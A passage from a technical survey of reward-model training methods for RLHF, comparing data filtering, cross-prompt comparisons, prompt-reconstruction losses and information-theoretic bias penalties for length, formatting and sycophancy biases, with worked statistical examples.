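Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that cross-prompt comparisons improved best-of-N selection in simulations with six language models and prompts from HH-RLHF. They trained small reward models on text embeddings, using 40,000 comparisons labelled by public reward models with added errors. The improvement depended on how similar the answers to each prompt were. When they used the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models that were of little use, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. When they used the best and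 worst answers, the type of comparison mattered much less. Randomly chosen answers had about the same average reward gap as the middle-ranked ones, so the case where cross-prompt comparisons help a lot may be common.

The simulated annotators are a serious limitation. If the public reward models learned from ordinary pairs, their training didn't determine how their scores compare across prompts. People may also struggle to compare a recipe with a fact about geography. The experiments measured the quality of the selected answers, not whether the reward model changes its ranking when the prompt changes.

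### Rewarding answers that reveal their prompt

Lu and colleagues keep the original pairs and use the prompt-reconstruction score described earlier to change the loss. They convert each response into 192 active features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents text with a small number of features at a time. A linear decoder predicts the prompt's internal representation from those features. The score $s$ is the squared error of this prediction, so a low score means the response reveals its prompt well.

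The decoder is trained on 20,000 prompts, each with four responses that share a subject but differ in style, so style is of little use to the decoder. It preferred an original response to a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% with only one response per prompt.

The reward model then trains on this loss, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the errors for the chosen and rejected responses and $k$ sets the strength of the effect:

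$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward gap is 1, which ordinarily gives a gradient multiplier of 0.27. If the chosen response reveals the prompt better than the rejected one and the added term is −1, the multiplier rises to 0.50. If it reveals the prompt less well and the term is +1, the multiplier falls to 0.12. The method therefore works much like reweighting, since it gives less influence to pairs whose labels conflict with the score.

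Lu and colleagues also show that the ideal solution to this loss is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error, so the model in effect learns to add a bonus for relevance.

It isn't obvious why that should help, because the decoder favoured the chosen response only about half the time. Lu and colleagues argue that the score adds information that the labels lack. For example, a bonus for relevance could counteract a preference for padding even if it doesn't predict which response annotators chose. Their rewriting tests offer some support for this. When one answer stayed on topic and another drifted, an ordinary nine-billion-parameter reward model preferred the on-topic answer only 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the model trained with the new loss. The new model also showed almost no preference between long and short versions of an answer, while the ordinary model had a clear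 length bias.

The gains on standard benchmarks are harder to attribute to the score. RewardBench accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each category, rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, while their version of RRM reached 85.93%. But they chose $k$ by comparing RewardBench results, and a weaker setting reached only 85.63%. They ran RRM with its published settings, so the small gap may be due to tuning. With the two-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher (75.51% vs. 74.54%).

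Like RRM, the method has difficulty with refusals. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response has a much higher error, which affects about 7% of the training pairs. Safety accuracy still fell in the larger model, from 89.73% to 88.24%. A relevant but false answer can also get the bonus, so the model still has to learn accuracy from the labels.

### Penalising a named bias

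*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, penalises a bias directly. The developer first labels each pair with a suspect attribute $b$, such as whether the chosen response is longer. The method, called DIR, then tries to maximise

$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The first term keeps the predicted preference informative about the pair, and lowering the Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on it. The second term makes the preference uninformative about the bias, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

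To estimate the second term, DIR trains a small classifier $q$ to predict $b$ from $h$, the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j} \log q(b_j \mid h_i)$$

The first part of the penalty measures how well the classifier predicts each pair's own label, and the second measures how well it predicts labels from the whole batch. If half the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, the penalty is 1.10 when the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0 when it can only guess. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier does worse.

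DIR modestly reduced the correlation between reward and response length on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, from 0.533 to 0.468. The ordinary reward model tended to score longer responses higher, even though the chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Removing pairs with longer chosen responses might therefore not remove the bias, since part of it may come from the starting model.

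Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard items from 47.88% to 64.41% but lowered it on the easy ones from 88.93% to 74.85%. Length is sometimes a useful cue, and the penalty discourages relying on it even then.

Policies also improved when trained with reward models that corrected for length. DIR's reward model raised a Llama 3.1 policy's average score over nine benchmarks from 62.83 to 66.20, while a public Skywork reward model raised it to 63.31. About three quarters of DIR's gain came from one trivia test, so the policy improved less broadly than the average suggests.

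One test of sycophancy used training data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened chosen responses more often than rejected ones. After training on the more heavily altered of two datasets, an ordinary model judged 79.7% of pairs correctly when the phrase opened the rejected response. DIR, which requires the bias to be specified, reached 86.2%. InfoRM, which compresses the model's representation without using information about any bias, reached 84.0%, so specifying the bias gave only a small advantage in this test.

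Penalising two biases at once can weaken each correction. On the less heavily altered dataset, the sycophancy penalty alone raised this accuracy from 82.6% to 88.6%, but adding a length penalty lowered it to 84.4%. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench still improved. None of these experiments tests whether DIR makes a reward model use the prompt. A model that can no longer rely on length could switch to another, unidentified cue found in the response alone.

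### How removal compares

| Approach | Original pairs | Main extra cost | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent filter | Discards some | Scoring every pair | Which scores mark harmful pairs |
| RRM | Keeps all | A first model, then 3.4 times as many training pairs | When an off-topic answer should lose |
| Cross-prompt comparisons | Collects new pairs | New labels | How to compare answers to different prompts |
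| Prompt reconstruction | Keeps all, with unequal influence | A small decoder and a score for each response | When a good answer should reveal its prompt |
| DIR | Keeps all | About a third more training time | Which biases to penalise, with a label for each pair |

Filtering can save training compute, while adding pairs or changing the loss uses more. But a developer needs much the same knowledge to filter out one bias as to penalise it. Once the developer can label which pairs favour longer responses, DIR can use those labels and still learn from whatever else is in the pairs.

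The clearest direct comparison concerns formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with planted pairs making up about 2% of the total. In each planted pair, the two responses had identical text, and the label favoured the one in bold or in a list. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version, where 50% is ideal, and its average score over four categories of a filtered RewardBench.

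| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Format-biased pairs removed | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% |

Removing pairs corrected the bias as well as DIR did, but it lowered the RewardBench score by 6 points, while DIR raised it by 4. The loss is suspiciously large, which weakens it as evidence against removal. The planted pairs contained no information except a false preference for formatting, so removing them alone should have done no harm. Either the filter also removed genuine pairs, or results vary considerably between training runs.

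Removing pairs has a clearer advantage when labels are wrong. RRM and DIR both keep the arithmetic pair that marks 112 as the answer to 17 × 6, and their added pairs and penalties don't correct it. Prompt reconstruction wouldn't reliably help either, since the question is equally hard to infer from "112" and "102". If a developer can confidently identify such a pair, the sensible choices are to remove it or reverse its label.

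## When does removing context-independent pairs discard useful signal?

Removing context-independent pairs discards useful signal when the cue that reveals the winner is part of general quality and the reward model doesn't learn it from the remaining pairs. Filtering without regard to which response won mainly makes the learned reward less precise, but removing pairs because the expected response won can erase a preference or even reverse it.

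### Two removal rules

Suppose the reward gap between two responses is

$$\Delta = w f + e(x)$$

Here $f$ is the difference between the responses in some feature that a reader can judge without the prompt, such as civility, and $w$ is that feature's weight in the reward. The product $wf$ is the prompt-free gap, and $e(x)$ is the prompt-related gap.

Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one response has the feature, the other lacks it, and both suit the prompt equally well. If the feature's true weight is 1 and its value differs by 1 between the responses, the response with the feature wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, or in about 731 of the pairs. Training recovers the weight from the ratio of wins to losses, since ln(731/269) is about 1. The table shows how different kinds of removal change the estimate.

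| What the filter removes | Feature wins | Feature loses | Estimated weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 731 | 269 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 60% of all pairs, at random | 292 | 108 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 60% of the pairs in which the feature won | 292 | 269 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 80% of the pairs in which the feature won | 146 | 269 | −0.61 | 0.10 |

Random removal leaves the estimate centred on 1 but makes it less certain. Removing 60% of the wins lowers the estimate to 0.08, and beyond about 63% the reward model scores responses without the feature higher. The drop to near zero is what the developer wanted if the feature is padding, as in the Moon pair, but if it is civility, as in the kettle pair, the reward model now barely penalises abuse.

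Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the general result for logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. If a filter keeps a share $k_1$ of the pairs in which the feature won and a share $k_0$ of those in which it lost, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{log-odds among the kept pairs} = \Delta + \ln\frac{k_1}{k_0}$$

Keeping 40% of the wins and all the losses shifts the log-odds by ln 0.4, or −0.92. Keeping equal shares of wins and losses leaves the log-odds unchanged. The share kept can also vary from pair to pair without causing a shift, provided it doesn't depend on which response won. A developer could therefore remove every pair with a large difference in civility, whichever response won, and a correctly specified model would still estimate the weight without bias.

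The estimate would be less certain, though, because large differences are informative. If half the pairs differ by 1 and half differ by 3, the pairs that differ by 3 supply about two thirds of the information about the weight. Removing them raises the standard error by 75%, compared with 41% for removing a random half. If the filter removes every pair that differs in civility, the remaining data contain no information about the weight, and the reward model keeps whatever preference it had before training.

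A pair with a total gap near 3 carries less than a fifth as much information about the prompt-related part as a pair with a gap near 0. Removing pairs with a large prompt-free gap therefore saves compute and loses fairly little useful signal if another source already teaches general quality.

### Which rule a score follows

A filter that uses the absolute size of the prompt-free gap follows the first rule, as long as the scoring model was not trained on the labels it is filtering. A filter that uses the signed gap follows the second. Suppose 1,000 pairs each compare a civil response with an abusive one, and the true prompt-free gap is 3. The civil response wins in about 953 pairs. A filter that permanently removed all pairs with a signed gap above 2 would leave only the 47 or so in which the abusive response won. Mao and colleagues also rank pairs by the signed gap, but their algorithm avoids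 this extreme because it skips pairs only temporarily.

With the score in bits, whether a filter removes a pair sometimes depends on which response won. If the prompt adds nothing, the pair scores zero whichever response won, so a filter that removes pairs with scores near zero treats both outcomes alike. But if the prompt raises the favoured response's chance of winning from 0.90 to 0.92, the pair scores 0.03 if that response won and −0.32 if it lost. A filter that removes pairs with scores within 0.1 of zero would then remove only the wins. Before using a score, a developer should check whether swapping the label would change which pairs the filter removes.

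### Removing length differences from SHP

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct removal experiment. They dropped every SHP pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, which reduced the training set from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO on the remaining pairs and tested it on unfiltered ones. Preference accuracy fell by only 0.11 points and reward accuracy remained stable, but the average answer shrank from 108.8 words to 56.6.

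Their filter looked at the size of the length difference and not at which response won, so the simple model predicts no bias in the weight on length. The stable accuracy fits that prediction, but the much shorter answers don't. There are several possible reasons:

- DPO takes a limited number of steps from its starting model, so it may never reach the best-fitting weight. Pairs with large length differences push hardest on that weight, and without them it may stay closer to where it started.
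- The model may have the wrong form. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that earlier corrections either left the relation between length and reward unspecified or assumed it was a straight line. If Reddit voters favour length mainly when one comment is much longer, removing those pairs removes most of the preference.
- The filtered run had 45% fewer pairs, so the policy may simply have moved less. Training on a random 110,000 pairs would have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report such a run.

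Removing the pairs changed the policy's behaviour a great deal while accuracy hardly moved, so accuracy on similar pairs is a poor test for lost signal. Length predicts the winner in SHP, so a policy that had lost all preference for length should have done worse on the unfiltered test pairs. Perhaps the policy still ranks longer comments higher but no longer writes long answers. The experiment also didn't measure whether the 57-word answers were as helpful as the longer ones.

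### The dispute over balancing datasets

Researchers in natural language processing argued about the same trade-off before preference data became common. *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of common-sense problems, introduced a filter called AFLite, which removes examples that are too easy to predict. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then tested it more widely.

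AFLite embeds each example with a model trained on a small part of the data. It splits the remaining examples at random many times, trains a simple classifier on one part of each split, and predicts the labels in the other part. An example's predictability is the share of predictions for it that are correct. AFLite removes the most predictable examples, then repeats the process on what is left. Because AFLite counts correct predictions, it follows the second removal rule.

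The case for filtering rests on how models perform on unfamiliar data. Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI, the language-inference dataset, to a third of its size and trained the language model RoBERTa on what remained. HANS tests whether a model wrongly infers one sentence from another because they share words or structure. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | All 550,000 examples | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
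|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, shared sequence of words | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, shared grammatical unit | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World knowledge and common sense | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

On HANS, training on the filtered set gave better results than training on either the random set or the full one, with only a third of the full set's examples. Unlike correcting biases by hand, filtering doesn't require the developer to name the bias first.

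Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are genuinely easy, rather than easy because of an artifact. With a stricter filter that kept 92,000 examples, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the remaining examples are harder for people too, and some probably have doubtful labels. The second removal rule would leave such examples in, since it keeps those whose labels contradict the prediction.

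*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing can fail in two opposite ways. The first is that too little balancing leaves some artifacts in the data. In the paper's toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the two-word phrases and then misread "not very good".

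Balancing the data too much leaves nothing to learn. One example is the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the output alone, so the data are already balanced for single inputs. Balancing the combinations of inputs as well would make the output random.

Preference data have some protection against this second failure. If a dataset contains the capitals pair under both an Australian and a New Zealand prompt, the two versions act like an XOR, because neither the prompt nor the responses alone determine the winner. A filter that receives only the responses can't predict either label, so it should keep both versions, whereas a filter that also receives the prompt could remove them. To preserve prompt-dependent pairs, AFLite should therefore use embeddings of the responses alone.

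Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection, that some predictable associations are sensible defaults, is harder to avoid. A system asked who the US president is, with no further context, should name the current one, even though a question about 2019 or a television series would have a different answer. Balancing the data to remove that association removes knowledge the system needs when the context is incomplete.

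General quality is a default of this kind. Users rarely request a coherent and civil answer, so the reward model has to favour one even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The objection applies to the kettle pair but hardly to the Moon pair, where the default itself is the problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky make a similar exception for social biases, which they think developers have good reason to remove even when those biases improve prediction. They also accept that balancing can reduce some artifacts, improve generalisation and save compute.

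The SNLI results slightly support their worry about defaults. Random removal beat filtering in only one category in the table, world knowledge and common sense, where it scored 2.5 points higher. But the full dataset scored lowest in that category, so losing examples can't fully explain the result.

### Safety and correctness

Removing pairs from safety data risks losing useful signal because clear examples are already scarce. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) filtered 92,840 pairs from two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, keeping only those with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 pairs, or 11.8%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because annotators chose the safer of two responses and often neither was safe.

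A response-only filter would probably remove many of those 10,931 pairs, because when one response refuses and the other explains how to commit a crime, the winner is easy to guess without the prompt. A filter might also target profanity, yet Zhang and colleagues consider it desirable that profane words help to predict the winner in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. If profane words didn't help, the data would fail to cover an important kind of harmful speech.

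An ordinary preference label can contain little safety signal, as medical comparisons show. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answer was rated no higher than the loser on a given safety criterion in 39% to 46% of cases, and it had no advantage on any criterion in 19.8% of votes. It was strictly worse on accuracy in only 2.1% of cases, so the labels are mostly uninformative about safety rather than wrong. A filter that removed pairs with an obviously dangerous answer would discard some of the few informative ones.

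Mao and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their algorithm raised both Safety and Reasoning scores. But the algorithm skips obvious pairs only temporarily, so the results don't show that removing them permanently is harmless.

The wording of the responses can determine whether a filter preserves evidence about correctness. "Canberra" and "Wellington" can't be ranked without the question, but "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Wellington is the capital of Australia" can, because only the first is true. A filter would remove the second pair as context-independent, even though it teaches the reward model to prefer true statements. It would also remove pairs in which one long solution has a visible arithmetic error.

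In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found signs that trying to remove a length bias can make reward models worse at judging correctness. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, they generated an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. They then measured how often five reward models scored each correct answer above the incorrect one.

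An older model, based on DeBERTa, favoured the verbose correct answers but was no better than chance with the concise ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to reduce the preference for long responses. This looks like the last row of the worked example, in which removing too many wins reverses the weight. It doesn't prove that removing pairs caused the newer models' bias, because Fein and colleagues didn't train the same models on uncurated data, and the curation involved more than removing pairs.

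*RRM* reported lower Reasoning scores after adding pairs, so removal isn't the only intervention that can lower them. By contrast, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* corrected for length through the loss function and found no decline in the policy's reasoning or knowledge.

### Small datasets and narrow prompts

Removing many pairs from a large dataset can often lose little signal because the pairs repeat the same information. When Le Bras and colleagues kept a random 92,000 of the 550,000 SNLI examples, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 88.3%. The loss is greater in a small dataset. If only 50 pairs differ in civility, the standard error of the weight in the worked example is 0.32. Removing 60% of those pairs at random raises it to 0.50, half the size of the weight.

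The effect of removing pairs also depends on what the model has already learned. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to 40% of its size and tested the resulting classifiers on unusual images. The best one scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random selection of the same size and 20.6% for the full dataset. The filtered examples were more useful than random ones, but not by enough to make up for the lost data. Le Bras and colleagues note that their language models had already learned a great deal from other text, while the image models started from scratch. Reward models usually start from language models, so removing pairs may harm them less, especially for qualities such as coherence that can be learned from ordinary text.

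Narrow prompt coverage can make a prompt-dependent preference look context-independent. Suppose every prompt in a dataset asks about a medical symptom, and annotators favour responses that advise seeing a doctor. The advice predicts the winner without the prompt, so a filter would remove these pairs. The reward model might then not learn to favour the advice for chest pain, but if the pairs were kept, it might learn to favour the same advice in a recipe. The developer needs pairs from other topics to teach the model the difference.

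Removal can also change which prompts dominate the fit. In an invented example from Fithian and Hastie, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A model with a single weight for oatmeal estimates it as 1.4 from the full population. From a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it estimates −0.83, even after the usual correction for sampling. The sign changes because the sample gives more influence to people without a family history.

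The preferred length could depend on the prompt if users want long essays but short answers to factual questions. A large reward model can learn separate preferences for the two kinds of prompt, but only if enough pairs of each kind remain after filtering. Nobody seems to have tested preference filters at different levels of prompt coverage. A developer can at least count how many pairs a filter removes from each topic, and how many of the remaining pairs test safety or correctness.

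### Lower weights and corrected losses

Giving context-independent pairs a lower weight instead of removing them lets every pair still contribute information about other features, but it doesn't prevent bias by itself. If the 731 wins in the worked example each get a weight of 0.4, they count as 292, and the estimated weight on the feature is again 0.08. To avoid the bias, the weights must depend on the size of the prompt-free gap and not on which response won.

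Lower weights may also have less effect on large models. Le Bras and colleagues cite a finding by Sagawa and colleagues that, in models with far more parameters than they need, removing examples from common groups protects rare groups better than giving the rare groups more weight. This favours filtering if the context-independent pairs mostly contain artifacts.

When the developer knows the chance of keeping each pair, another option is to correct the loss. Let $k_c$ be the chance of keeping a pair with its actual label, and $k_r$ the chance if the other response had won. The corrected loss is

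$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\Delta + \ln\frac{k_c}{k_r}\right)$$

In the worked example, an added term of −0.92 for the remaining wins and +0.92 for the losses restores the weight of 1. The correction can't work if the filter removed every win, because none remain to be weighted more heavily. It is also suitable only when the developer wants the preference back, which is true of civility but not padding.

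Fithian and Hastie use this correction to train on surprising examples without distorting the result. They first fit a rough model, then keep each example with the probability that the rough model assigns to the wrong answer. In the worked example, a rough model with the right weight of 1 would keep about 197 wins and 197 losses. Training on those pairs alone gives a weight of 0, and the correction adds back the 1.

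If logistic regression is the right model and the rough model is good and independent of the data, the variance of the final estimate is twice that from the full dataset. Keeping up to five times as many examples cuts the increase to 20%. The method also shows that the difficulty filters described earlier can erase what the scoring model had learned if they keep mostly hard pairs without a correction. The method seems to be untested on reward models.

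### Returning pairs and separating the rewards

Mao and colleagues reinsert skipped pairs, which gives partial protection without a corrected loss. This acts more like a cap on the preference than a removal of it, but a cap also limits legitimate preferences.

A developer can also teach general quality with a separate model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs, with chosen and rejected responses of comparable length across the dataset. A second reward model learned safety from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Filtering the helpfulness pairs wouldn't remove the safety model's training signal, because that model learns from its own labels.

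During DeepSeek-R1's policy training, each general query belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and receives only the corresponding reward, so the safety model wouldn't penalize an abusive answer to a helpfulness query. Adding the two rewards on every query would fix this, but someone would have to choose their weights. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't compare the two-model design with a single reward model, so it shows that the design is practical but not that it preserves more signal.

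The opposite approach is to model the artifact separately. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trains a small model to predict how much of the reward comes from length, without assuming a linear relationship, and reports improvements with both best-of-N selection and DPO. This approach keeps all the pairs, but the developer has to identify the artifact and allow for cases where length reflects real quality.

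Fein and colleagues make the correction after training. They average the reward model's internal states for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct ones, and scale the result to a direction $p$ of length 1. They then remove that direction from the internal state $h$ of any new response before computing its reward:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The correction reduced length bias in both older and newer models without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It also worked for biases about expressions of uncertainty and answer order, but not for sycophancy or preferences about a particular language model's style. If the correction removes useful signal, the developer can switch it off, whereas undoing a filter requires retraining the reward model.
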